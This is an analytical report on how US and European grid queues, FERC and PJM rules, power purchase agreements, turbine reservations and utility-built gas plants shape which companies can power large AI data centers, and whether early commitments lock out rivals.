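Many of the best-known grid delays affect power plants, which wait separately from large loads. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describes PJM's procedures in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Power plant developers apply during a set window. PJM studies their projects together in three rounds, and after each round developers decide whether to continue. Applications for the first full cycle under these rules closed on April 27, 2026, and PJM (2025) expected to finish the cycle in April 2028.

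A data center normally applies to the local utility instead, under that utility's procedures. PJM's independent market monitor wanted a formal queue for large loads, which would have kept them off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. PJM's board chose other measures, and FERC denied the monitor's complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*.

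The power plant queue can still delay a data center. If too few plants get through it, PJM may not have enough electricity for new customers at peak times. A data center developer that wants to bring its own plant may also have to get it through the queue.

### From request to working connection

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a data center in Ohio. It finds land and asks the local utility for a connection, with a schedule showing how the site's demand will grow. Many data centers start well below their final demand, as PJM's utilities told FERC.

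The utility's engineers add the site to a computer model of the network. They look for lines that would overload and places where the voltage would drop, including when another line is out of service. Data centers need extra checks because a brief disturbance can make hundreds of megawatts of servers disconnect at once.

Developers usually pay towards these studies in advance. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed simulation. FERC accepted the deposits partly because they would discourage speculative requests. But even a 100 MW site costs about $4.4 billion at the typical prices Epoch AI gives, so $310,000 will deter only the least serious applicants.

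If the network is too weak, the utility plans upgrades. In PJM, the utility usually puts these in its own local plan, and PJM checks only that they do not harm the wider network. Customers in the utility's area share the cost of these local upgrades, while larger regional projects can raise costs in other areas. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in demand in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Most of that growth came from data centers, according to Buckeye.

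The developer and the utility then sign an agreement, which typically sets the site's maximum demand, its growth schedule and what the developer owes if it uses less than agreed. After construction and testing, the utility energises the site (switches on its power supply).

FERC wants grid operators to finish studies of large loads in 60 to 90 days, according to a Willkie Farr & Gallagher client note (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Faster studies would help most where the grid already has spare capacity. Elsewhere, the utility still has to build upgrades, and large transformers alone can take years to arrive.

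### Waits in Europe

A data center can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and five to seven years in the United Kingdom. The Carnegie model's estimate of 34 months is shorter than the UK figure, but it starts at project approval and includes sites that begin on their own gas power.

Long queues have also led European authorities to change who goes first. In December 2025 Britain's grid operator, NESO, reordered its queue of power plants and storage projects by readiness and national need. Many projects that had applied years earlier lost their connection dates. Dutch rules let network operators take back contracted capacity that a customer doesn't use. These rules make an early application much less valuable than in a queue with a fixed order.

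### The US rules, October 2025 to November 2026

For most of the US grid's history, states have mostly overseen the connection of factories and data centers. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail sales, local wires and the siting of power plants. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department directed FERC to extend federal rules to large loads so that their connections would be "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The proposal covered loads above 20 MW and suggested studying data centers and power plants together.

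FERC's next major step was on co-location, where a data center sits beside a power plant and takes electricity from it directly. In November 2024, FERC had blocked an expansion of one such arrangement at the Susquehanna nuclear plant. In its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (December 18, 2025), it found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to offer new kinds of grid service. A data center can now seek to reserve a limited amount of power from the grid and rely on the plant beside it for the rest. It can also ask for interim service, which PJM may interrupt, while the utility builds upgrades. Before this, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait until every necessary upgrade was complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

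On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to all six regional grid operators under its authority. Their regions account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW for large loads, higher than the Energy Department's 20 MW. It also suggested accepting applications all year, charging a non-refundable fee and requiring larger financial commitments as a project advances. Applicants would have to disclose any similar pending requests.

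These orders protect companies that already have agreements. FERC said it did not intend "to disrupt existing commercial arrangements", and it asked for enough time to complete deals that were nearly finished. A company that signed in 2025 can therefore expect to keep its terms, while one that signs later has to meet whatever the new rules require. This protection is the strongest support in the federal orders for the idea that early commitments bring a lasting advantage.

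PJM asked for 90 more days to respond. In August it proposed a separate plan for periods when it doesn't have enough power plants. Under its *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), a large load could connect without bringing new generating capacity but would have to reduce its demand or switch to backup power in certain circumstances. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would cut the part of the large load's demand not covered by new capacity before calling on customers who had already agreed to reduce theirs.

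On October 9, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its proposed registry of large loads, but rejected the rest of PJM's interconnection plan. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* says FERC did so because parts of the plan appeared to be outside its authority, and PJM hadn't shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Howland (2026) writes in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, in the trade publication Utility Dive, that the plan intruded on the states' powers.

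PJM responded to the June order on November 16 with a plan called Fast Energization. PJM would study power plants and large loads together, which it expects to cut the time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Applicants would have to provide money and proof of readiness earlier. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other grid operators' filings dealt with flexible demand, bring-your-own-power rules and making costs clearer.

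Some of the customers who are supposed to benefit from PJM's plan oppose it. John Miller, who works on transmission policy for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that a single joint queue would slow down both power plants and their customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). A joint study could avoid duplicated work, but it might delay a data center because of problems with power plants it doesn't depend on. FERC still has to decide whether to approve the plan.

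More than a year after the Energy Department's directive, PJM had a definition and a registry but no approved federal procedure for connecting large loads that aren't beside a power plant. The delay probably helps companies with existing agreements, because their competitors still face slow and uncertain procedures.

### Who benefits from different queue rules

A first-come rule rewards companies for applying early, even if they aren't ready to build. Applications are cheap, so a developer with no tenant and little money can get ahead of a company that has both, then try to sell it the project. Most of the benefit then goes to whoever guessed early where companies would want to build data centers.

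Readiness rules favor companies that have already secured land, money and equipment. PJM's main queue for power plants already uses such a rule. In June 2026 FERC approved an additional fast track for plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years, with up to ten applications a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Large companies can put down deposits at several sites and order transformers before they know which project will go ahead, so they might beat a small developer with a better site.

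In practice, bring-your-own-power rules help companies that can pay for turbines or sign a contract with a new plant. SPP offers a quicker study for a plant that will serve only one large load no more than two substations away. A separate SPP service lets a customer connect a large load for up to seven years while arranging a permanent supply, if the customer accepts interruptions.

During a seven-year wait for a permanent right to grid power, a latecomer using interruptible power could run one set of chips for four years and the next for three. Interruptions would cost it money because idle chips earn nothing, but batteries or generators could cover many of the short ones. This weakens the claim that early grid connections keep rivals out.

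Readiness rules and bring-your-own-power rules both reduce the advantage of applying early, but they favor companies with a lot of capital. Hyperscalers may therefore keep getting the best connections even if application dates stop mattering. Compute would then remain concentrated, more because of these companies' capital than their early places in the queue.

### Speculative requests

A developer that hasn't chosen a site can ask several utilities for power and later drop all but one of the requests. If every utility includes the project in its forecast, the regional total counts the same demand several times. Comments to FERC warned that speculative requests also delay studies, distort the results for other customers and can leave them paying for lines nobody needs. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted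 the year before.

Utilities can discourage such requests by charging for capacity that customers reserve but don't use. AEP Ohio, which serves the cluster of data centers around Columbus, paused new data center agreements in 2023. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a special tariff, or set of prices and terms, for new data centers above 25 MW. The customer must pay AEP Ohio's delivery charges on at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the site builds up its demand. Customers must also show that they can afford the project, and they must pay a fee if they cancel.

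Data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW after the tariff took effect. Some of the 17 GW that dropped out may have been real projects whose developers found better terms elsewhere. Even so, the original queue was a poor measure of how much developers were going to build, since more than half of it disappeared once places became expensive.

FERC's June orders encourage grid operators to use similar agreements. Large customers would guarantee a minimum payment toward upgrades, which would protect everyone else if a data center never opened or used less power than planned.

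Forecasts can also exaggerate a shortage of power plants. PJM fell short of its target for spare generating capacity and planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW from new sources. FERC only partly approved the plan in September 2026, and PJM delayed the purchase. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, attributes FERC's objections mainly to how PJM would divide the cost. By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then estimated PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

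The purchase covers only the gap between expected demand and supply, so a modest change in demand can almost eliminate it. The 91% fall from 6,800 to 630 MW therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten data center projects were speculative. The difference of about 6.2 GW is roughly a fifth of the 30 GW that PJM had expected data centers to add between 2024 and 2030, and some of that 6.2 GW may be delayed rather than canceled. Still, a forecast error of this size could make a manageable shortage look like an emergency.

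*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the Energy Department urged continuous tracking of projects after they apply, to record whether each one opens, shrinks, falls behind or gets cancelled. PJM could then charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused PJM to buy them. The records would also make it easier to see which companies are holding capacity they don't use.

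### Bitcoin mines that became AI data centers

A grid connection can outlast the business that first asked for it, as it has at some bitcoin mines. A mine is a building full of specialised computers that earn bitcoin by doing calculations, which takes a large supply of cheap power. As AI companies ran short of sites with power, mine owners found that their grid connections could be worth more than their computers.

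Core Scientific, a US bitcoin mining company, filed for bankruptcy in 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it agreed to host about 200 MW of computing equipment for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. Later deals brought the total to about 590 MW. In 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy the company for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

The Lake Mariner site in western New York had a coal plant that closed in 2020. TeraWulf then built a bitcoin mine there to use the existing grid equipment. In August 2025 TeraWulf agreed to lease space at the site to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, for ten years. Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's payments.

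When a cryptocurrency mining site is converted to an AI data center, little besides the land and the power supply can be reused. Mining buildings usually lack the liquid cooling, backup power and fast data connections that AI chips need, so the owner has to rebuild. Some miners also get cheaper power by agreeing to shut down when the grid is short of electricity, and an AI tenant may not accept those shutdowns.

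The conversions support the view that a grid connection can be the most durable part of a site, but they give less support to the idea that it brings control of compute. CoreWeave and its customers decide what to run on the chips at Core Scientific's sites, while Core Scientific collects rent. Another miner, IREN, kept a larger role by agreeing to buy the chips itself and sell their use to Microsoft for about $9.7 billion over five years, but Microsoft still decides what to run on them.

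Each of these deals also gave an AI company power that someone else had secured years earlier. CoreWeave and Microsoft hadn't applied for the grid connections but could pay to use them, so the early holder's main advantage was the price it could charge.

### When a company can transfer, lose or hoard its place

A working grid connection normally stays with the site, so a company can get one by buying or leasing the property, although the utility may have to approve the new customer. A place in the queue is harder to sell separately, so developers often sell the company that made the request, along with its land.

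FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) allows a replacement power plant in PJM to take over a retiring plant's grid rights without going through the main queue. FERC had rejected an earlier version because it could have let companies extend their deadlines almost indefinitely. The approved process limits how long the rights can remain unused, according to JD Supra's *FERC Accepts PJM's Replacement Generation Interconnection Process*. A similar rule for data centers would let companies sell connections they no longer wanted but make it harder to hold unused ones for years just to keep rivals out.

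A company can lose its place in the queue over paperwork. The nuclear developer Oklo applied to connect a 750 MW project in Virginia on April 27, 2026, the last day of PJM's application window. In May, PJM found six problems with the application. Oklo said it fixed them on time, but in June PJM identified five more possible problems, including Oklo's failure to resubmit a modelling report and checklist with its corrections. PJM removed the project in August, and FERC upheld the decision in September. Oklo had said missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*.

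A signed agreement is safer, as long as the customer pays and meets its deadlines. Once the site is operating, a utility would usually need a serious reason to disconnect it, such as unpaid bills or a danger to the grid. Without a rule like the Dutch one on unused capacity, the customer could keep its connection for decades.

Hoarding of grid capacity is difficult to identify because data centers take years to reach full demand. A site that has reserved 300 MW and uses 60 MW in its first year may be on schedule, or it may be holding the other 240 MW to keep it from a competitor. Its electricity use would look the same in both cases.

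Minimum payments are unlikely to stop a rich company from reserving more power than it needs. At the Carnegie model's US price, 85% of a 100 MW site's electricity bill is about $56 million a year. In the same model, opening a site that size a year late costs $543 million. A company could therefore pay for unused power for more than nine years before spending as much as a one-year delay would cost. AEP Ohio's minimum would be smaller still, because it applies only to the cheaper delivery part of the bill. A developer that expects to need the power therefore has good reason to reserve too much of it early. To prevent that, a regulator would probably have to set a deadline for the company to use its capacity or give it up.

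## Long-term contracts for nuclear and gas power

A data center needs a supply of electricity as well as a grid connection. Many operators secure that supply through a power purchase agreement (PPA) with the owner of a particular plant. If early buyers contract for most of the available power until the 2040s, later buyers might struggle to run a data center even where the grid has the capacity to connect one. Whether that can happen depends on what a PPA reserves for its buyer.

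### What the buyer and seller agree

Companies rarely publish a whole PPA. Amazon's contract for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is better known than most because executives of the seller, Talen Energy, described its terms to investors in June 2025. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* reports their account. Pillsbury has also described the terms that data center PPAs usually include.

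Suppose a company agrees to buy 100 MW for 15 years at $80 per megawatt-hour. If it used the full 100 MW all year, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours and pay about $70 million.

The amount of power under contract often rises in stages as the data center fills up. Amazon's contract sets it at between 840 and 1,200 MW in 2029 and between 1,680 and 1,920 MW in 2032, depending on how quickly Amazon builds. The plant's output also has to suit the data center's demand. A wind farm may produce most at night, when the buyer needs less, while a reactor runs steadily almost all the time.

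Most contracts run for 10 to 20 years because the seller's lenders want a long, predictable income. Some data center companies would prefer five to ten years so they can adapt as technology changes. Amazon's contract lasts 17 years, to 2042, and Talen Energy (2025) mentions options to extend it. The licenses for Susquehanna's two reactors expire in 2042 and 2044, so a long extension would also require regulators to renew them.

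The price may be fixed or rise on a schedule. In Amazon's contract with Talen, it rises by 2% a year from 2028. Talen expects to receive up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume, or about $83 per megawatt-hour if Amazon takes the full amount every hour. In 2024 the plant's all-in cost was less than $24 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive. Costs will have risen by the 2030s, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why Talen was eager to sign.

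For hoarding, the most important contract term is the charge for unused power. Under a strict "take-or-pay" clause, the company in the example would owe the full $70 million a year even if it used nothing. Amazon's contract with Talen is milder. If Amazon takes less than the minimum volume, it pays the difference between the contract price and the market price, up to a cap. Under these terms, at a market price of $50, the company in the example would owe $30 for each unused megawatt-hour, or about $26 million a year. At a market price above $80, it would owe nothing, because the seller could get more for the power elsewhere.

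Either way, the seller can offer the unused electricity to someone else. A company that signs for too much power under terms like Amazon's therefore takes a financial risk but doesn't keep the power from its rivals. A grid connection, by contrast, can sit idle while other companies wait for capacity.

Plants also break down or shut for refueling, and a grid operator may order a plant to produce less. The contract specifies who pays for replacement power at those times. Talen can cover an outage at Susquehanna from its other plants, most of which burn gas or oil, though that electricity would not count as carbon-free. Whether a data center is protected from an order to reduce its own demand depends on the terms of its grid connection, not on the power contract.

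A buyer that no longer wants its PPA may be able to transfer it. The contract sets the conditions, which usually include a test of the new buyer's finances, and may set similar conditions for the sale of either party. One AI developer can therefore transfer its PPA to another that has strong enough finances or a guarantor.

Contracts normally also let either party terminate after a serious default by the other, such as unpaid bills or insolvency, and make the defaulting party cover the loss. If the company in the example defaulted with ten years left and the market price stayed at $50, the seller would lose about $26 million a year, or $193 million in total when discounted at 6%. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW data center in the United States is worth about $10 billion, so even an expensive exit would cost around 2% of the site's value. Although a long PPA is a serious commitment for a power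 company, it would hardly stop a hyperscaler from moving.

Who signs the power contract also matters. In a building with many tenants, the developer usually buys the power and passes it on through the leases. Hyperscalers often prefer to buy directly from the generator, in which case the tenant holds the contract. If such a tenant left, the landlord would keep the grid connection but need a new electricity supply.

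### Financial, grid-delivered and co-located power

Some PPAs deliver no electricity to the buyer. In a financial or "virtual" PPA, the data center buys its electricity from the local utility as usual, and the power plant sells its output on the wholesale market. The two companies settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price. At a fixed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the plant $30 when the market price is $50, and the plant pays the buyer $20 when it is $100. The plant gets a steady income and the buyer gets some protection against high prices. If the plant is a wind or solar farm, the buyer usually gets renewable energy certificates as well.

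The buyer in a financial PPA can be far from the plant and can move without ending the contract. A rival can still connect a data center next to the plant and buy electricity from the same grid. The contract therefore falls far short of step 2 of the argument, which requires rights to be scarce, long-term and exclusive.

Under a physical PPA with grid delivery, the buyer owns the electricity the plant sends out, and the local utility carries it. The buyer has to be in the same grid region as the plant. In states that don't let customers choose their supplier, the utility has to act as an intermediary. This kind of contract limits where a company can use its power but doesn't tie it to one site, because a region as large as PJM's offers many locations.

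Co-location ties power to a place, because only a site within reach of the plant's equipment can use it. But Pillsbury expects the data center and the plant to each want a separate grid connection, so that neither has a stranded asset if the other fails. With those connections, the data center could keep operating after its contract with the plant ended, and the plant could sell power to others.

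### Why Amazon and Talen changed their contract

Amazon's first agreement at Susquehanna used co-location. In 2024 Amazon paid Talen $650 million for a data center campus beside the plant, where it planned 960 MW of capacity. World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* describes minimum power commitments that rose in steps of 120 MW, each at a fixed price for its first ten years.

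The existing connection agreement let the campus take 300 MW directly from the plant. PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve 480 MW, with room to grow to 960 MW. AEP and Exelon, which own utilities in the region, objected that Amazon could avoid grid costs that other customers would have to pay. FERC rejected the request by two votes to one in November 2024.

Talen and Amazon kept working together but changed how Amazon would get the power. Susquehanna would send its electricity to the PJM grid, Talen would sell it to Amazon as a retail supplier, and the utility PPL would deliver it. Amazon would pay the usual grid charges, which answered the main objection, and the contract needed no special approval from FERC. The companies planned to switch over in spring 2026, while one of the reactors was down for refueling.

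The new contract was also twice as large, at up to 1,920 MW. Amazon gave up an option to stop at 480 MW, but it gained the right to use the power at any of its data centers in Pennsylvania. Cole Moeller, a Talen executive, said this would let Amazon build several campuses at the same time. Losing the exclusive connection to the plant therefore seems to have done Amazon little harm.

Before Amazon came to Susquehanna, a bitcoin mine called Nautilus had a lease there and a supply of nuclear power at below-market prices. As part of its deal with Amazon, Talen agreed to end the lease and free the land and equipment for Amazon. This was easier than removing an unwilling tenant because Talen had owned most of the mine. Still, the mine's earlier arrival gave it little protection once Amazon came with a more valuable use for the power.

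Co-location comes closer to meeting step 2 than any other kind of power contract. Few plants are large enough to supply a frontier data center and have suitable land beside them, and two data centers can't use the same direct supply. But regulators can limit the arrangement even after a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, as the Susquehanna case shows. FERC's more recent orders make co-location in PJM easier again, with conditions on how the data center uses the grid.

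### Google and Amazon's contracts with Constellation

Constellation, which runs the largest fleet of nuclear plants in the United States, announced a deal with Amazon on September 30, 2026, and another with Google on October 6. Together, the deals support almost 1.1 GW of extra nuclear capacity (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

Google's deal consists of two contracts, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). One runs for 20 years and covers 890 MW of new capacity from "uprates", which are upgrades that raise the output of working reactors. The other runs for 15 years and covers 2,700 MW from plants Constellation already operates in PJM. About three-quarters of the 3,590 MW total is existing output.

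Constellation will replace or improve turbines, steam generators and control systems at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It plans to invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. That cost is well above the range McKinsey gives for gas and solar supplies, but uprates need no new site and can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection. Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028. In Google's own account, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Peterson Corio (2026) expects all of them to be finished before the end of 2032.

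Amazon's 20-year contract covers 690 MW from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. About 190 MW of that will come from uprates between 2030 and 2032, according to Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Clean Energy Center*. The licenses for the plant's two reactors expire in 2034 and 2036, so Constellation can supply Amazon for the full term, into the late 2040s, only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renews them. The commission has not yet decided whether to do so.

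Other recent nuclear contracts include even less new capacity.

| Buyer and seller's plant | Total (MW) | New capacity (MW) | New share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, several Constellation plants | 3,590 | 890 | 25% | 20 years for new output, 15 for existing |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | None yet | 0% | 17 years |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | 30 | 3% | 20 years |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 | 28% | 20 years |
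| Walmart, Dresden | 176 | 30 | 17% | Two 15-year terms |

These contracts total about 7.5 GW, of which only 15% is new. The details of the Meta contract come from Constellation (2025), and those of the Walmart contract from Constellation (2026). Amazon and Talen are looking into uprates and small modular reactors, which would be new and much smaller than Susquehanna's reactors, but their contract doesn't depend on either.

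Restarting a closed reactor adds much more to the grid. Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which shut in 2019 and has a capacity of about 835 MW. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reports that Constellation now calls it the Crane Clean Energy Center and expects to restart it in the second half of 2027. Google has a similar agreement for a reactor of more than 600 MW in Iowa. But few closed reactors are fit to restart, so later buyers will probably have to choose between uprates, output from existing plants and new plants.

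### Whether buying existing output keeps rivals out

Constellation's 2,700 MW already flowed into the PJM grid before the Google deal and will continue to do so. Data centers in the region will draw from the same shared supply whether or not they have a contract with Constellation. The deal gives Google a guaranteed price for 15 years, while a rival without a contract pays the market price.

Oracle's agreement at the Point Beach nuclear plant in Wisconsin is an unusually clear example of a power contract that shifts costs. Oracle is building a large data center in the state and has offered to "subscribe" to part of the plant's output. If state regulators approve the plan, Oracle will take on about $300 million of rising costs that utility customers would otherwise pay, while the same reactors continue to supply the same grid.

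Joseph Bowring, who heads the company that monitors PJM's markets, thinks data centers should have to bring new power supplies with them. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Bowring's company found that forecasts of data center growth raised the plants' revenue from one auction by $9.3 billion. Households and other businesses pay most of that through their electricity bills.

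Most of this increase comes from the new demand. If Google built the same data centers and bought its power on the open market, PJM would still need more plants at peak times and prices would still rise. Buying existing output mainly protects Google from the increase. Peterson Corio writes that other customers will bear none of the cost of the uprates. That may well be true of construction costs, but it doesn't address the effect on power prices when Google's demand grows faster than the new supply.

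Higher electricity prices could seriously harm a household or an aluminium smelter, but they are unlikely to exclude another AI developer. In the Carnegie model, even a doubled electricity price costs a US data center less than a one-year delay would.

Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, defends selling power from existing plants by saying that if every data center had to wait for new ones, "we might as well hand over the keys to China." In the second quarter of 2026, his company signed contracts for about 920 MW, all but 30 MW of it from plants that were already running. Dominguez has a good case for letting data centers connect while the grid has spare power. But that power exists whether or not anyone signs a 20-year contract for it, so his argument supports fast connections more than these deals.

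A contract could add to supply by keeping open a plant that would otherwise close. The best example is the Clinton plant in Illinois, which its former owner planned to shut in 2017 until the state agreed to subsidize it. Meta's contract begins when those subsidies end in June 2027. Closure seems less likely now that demand is rising and power prices are higher. Still, a reactor near the end of its license needs a lot of investment to run for another 20 years, and an owner can justify that more easily with a buyer already under contract.

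Contracts for existing plants' output would become a barrier to rivals if regulators required every data center to show that it had its own power supply and accepted those contracts as proof. Google's contract for 2,700 MW of existing output would then help its data centers qualify for connection, while latecomers would have to find plants without a buyer, which are dwindling in number. If regulators counted only new capacity, as PJM proposed in August for periods of short supply, that contract would not help Google get connected, and the 890 MW of uprates could be much more valuable to it than the 2,700 MW of existing output.

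In November 2026, Constellation began offering contracts that combine its existing reactors with batteries, new generation, or agreements by other customers to reduce their demand, according to *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026).

The market is still open to newcomers. The five contracts in the table cover less than a tenth of US nuclear capacity, and Walmart signed its first contract of this kind in June 2026. A company that insists on existing nuclear power might find little left in a few years, but one that only needs electricity can use gas, or solar power with batteries. Although grid-delivered contracts for existing output are long and somewhat scarce, they currently prevent hardly anyone from building frontier compute.

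### Reserving a place in a turbine factory

New gas power is often limited by how many turbines manufacturers can build each year. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. A customer can pay a deposit to reserve a production slot before placing a firm order. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova had about 80 GW of orders and reservations, roughly four years of production at the 20 GW a year it was aiming to reach in 2026.

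Unlike a contract for existing nuclear output, a reserved production slot for a gas turbine makes other buyers wait for the next one. A buyer with plenty of cash can also reserve slots for projects that may never go ahead, much as developers have made speculative requests for grid connections. The deposit is usually non-refundable, but it is small compared with the cost of opening a data center late.

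The advantage lasts for only a few years, though. Once the turbine arrives, the holder has a power plant but no further claim on the factory's output. High prices also attract new suppliers. In December 2025 Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is best known for trying to build a supersonic passenger jet. Together the turbines would supply 1.2 GW, about as much as Abilene's first eight buildings need at full load. Boom had not yet delivered a turbine to anyone, so the order shows that buyers will gamble on an unproven supplier to avoid the queue.

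A latecomer can also outbid others for a turbine. In the Carnegie model, paying double for turbines costs a site about as much as a three-month delay, so a developer could benefit overall from paying the higher price if that let it open a few months earlier. Turbine slots are scarce and exclusive enough to affect who opens a data center in 2028, but they are much too short-lived to explain who would control compute in 2045.

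### On-site gas plants as a bridge to the grid

A developer that can't get a large turbine can link many small generators instead. Some are turbines adapted from aircraft engines, while others are piston engines like those on a large ship. They can often arrive on trailers and start within months. The data center runs on them until its grid connection is ready, then keeps them as a backup, sells their power or sends them to another site.

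Small on-site gas generators usually turn less of their fuel into electricity than a large plant that also captures heat from its exhaust. That would be a serious drawback for most factories, but on-site power can save an AI data center about a year, which is worth far more than the extra fuel costs.

This makes on-site gas one of the best ways for a newcomer to catch up. The operator doesn't need permission from whichever company got the local grid connection first. It still needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity, an air pollution permit and space for the generators, which limits where it can build. Supplying several gigawatts would also take a very large number of small generators.

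On-site gas also weakens step 2 from the holder's side. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own power generation at a site can take much of that investment away if the generators are mobile or rented, so it may be less committed to the site than its spending suggests. The pipeline connection and permits stay behind, and a new owner could probably use them.

### Gas plants that a Louisiana utility is building for Meta

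Utilities can also build power plants mainly to serve one customer. Meta is constructing Hyperion, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. In August 2025, state regulators allowed the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, to build three gas plants to support the data center. The plants have a combined capacity of about 2.26 GW, and Entergy put their cost at about $3.2 billion.

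Entergy will own the plants and connect them to its grid. Meta will buy power from Entergy under a 15-year contract with minimum payments and charges for leaving early. Gas plants of this type typically run for 30 years or more, so Meta's contract covers about half of the plants' lives, and Entergy has to find someone to pay for the rest.

A regulated utility normally recovers the cost of a plant from its customers over the plant's life, with a return for investors on top. If Entergy spread the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, half of it, or $1.6 billion, would remain unpaid when Meta's contract ended. Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers. Without Meta or a replacement, they would face a bill of roughly $1,450 each, before the investors' return. (This is a simplified calculation. The actual amount will depend on the contract's minimum payments and on how regulators set prices.)

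The plants might still be useful without Meta. Entergy could use them to replace older plants or supply new factories, and another technology company could take over the data center. If demand keeps growing, customers might be glad to have 15-year-old gas plants that Meta has half paid for, but if it doesn't, they could be paying for power nobody needs. Meta will decide in the 2040s whether to stay, and Entergy's other customers will have to accept the result.

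Meta also has a way to leave the buildings. In October 2025, it moved Hyperion into a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl own 80%. Meta leases the site back for an initial four years, with options to extend, and has guaranteed part of the property's value for the first 16 years. The data center now depends on a four-year lease, a 15-year power contract and 30-year power plants. The shortest of these commitments is the lease held by Meta, which will use the compute, although the guarantee would make leaving early expensive.

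The arrangement gives Meta an advantage, because it adds several gigawatts of new supply and few rivals could persuade a utility to build on that scale. But Meta doesn't own the plants, and their power reaches the data center over Entergy's grid. Another company could use them if Meta left, and a rival can ask a different utility for the same deal. By the standard of step 2, utility plants built for one customer are very long-lived but only partly exclusive. They seem to lock in the utility's customers more firmly than they do control of the compute.

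### A few companies sign most of the contracts

BloombergNEF, a research firm that tracks energy deals, counted 55.9 GW of corporate contracts for clean power worldwide in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed 49% of that, or about 27 GW. In a single 2024 deal, Microsoft arranged for the investment company Brookfield to develop more than 10.5 GW of renewable power for it between 2026 and 2030, equal to almost a fifth of what all companies contracted for in 2025.

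The four companies signed a high share of new contracts, but their purchases in 2025 amount to well under 1% of the world's generating capacity. Many of the contracts are for wind and solar farms, and developers can keep building more of these. The companies' share of contracts therefore does not show that they have bought half of the clean power available to AI. The count also leaves out gas.

The figure is better evidence of which customers power companies want. A developer that borrows money to build a plant must convince its lenders that the buyer will still be paying in 15 or 20 years. Pillsbury notes that many generators would rather sign with a hyperscaler than with the company that owns the data center. A young AI company may have to post a large sum as security or find a richer partner to guarantee its payments, as Fluidstack did with Google at TeraWulf's site.

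The hyperscalers have a lasting advantage in buying electricity because of their credit, not the contracts they have already signed. A hyperscaler that lost all of its PPAs could negotiate new ones on good terms, while a startup that inherited those PPAs would soon have to show that it could pay for them.

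## Rights to water

Electricity can reach a data center from hundreds of miles away, but cooling water usually comes from a nearby river, aquifer or city supply. Some rights to that water have no end date, so a company that arrives early could take water that a later one needs. This would support step 2 of the argument, unless later companies can manage without that water.

### How much water a data center uses

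Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 390 gallons (1,500 liters) per megawatt-hour of electricity. Most sites evaporate much less because outside air removes some of the heat.

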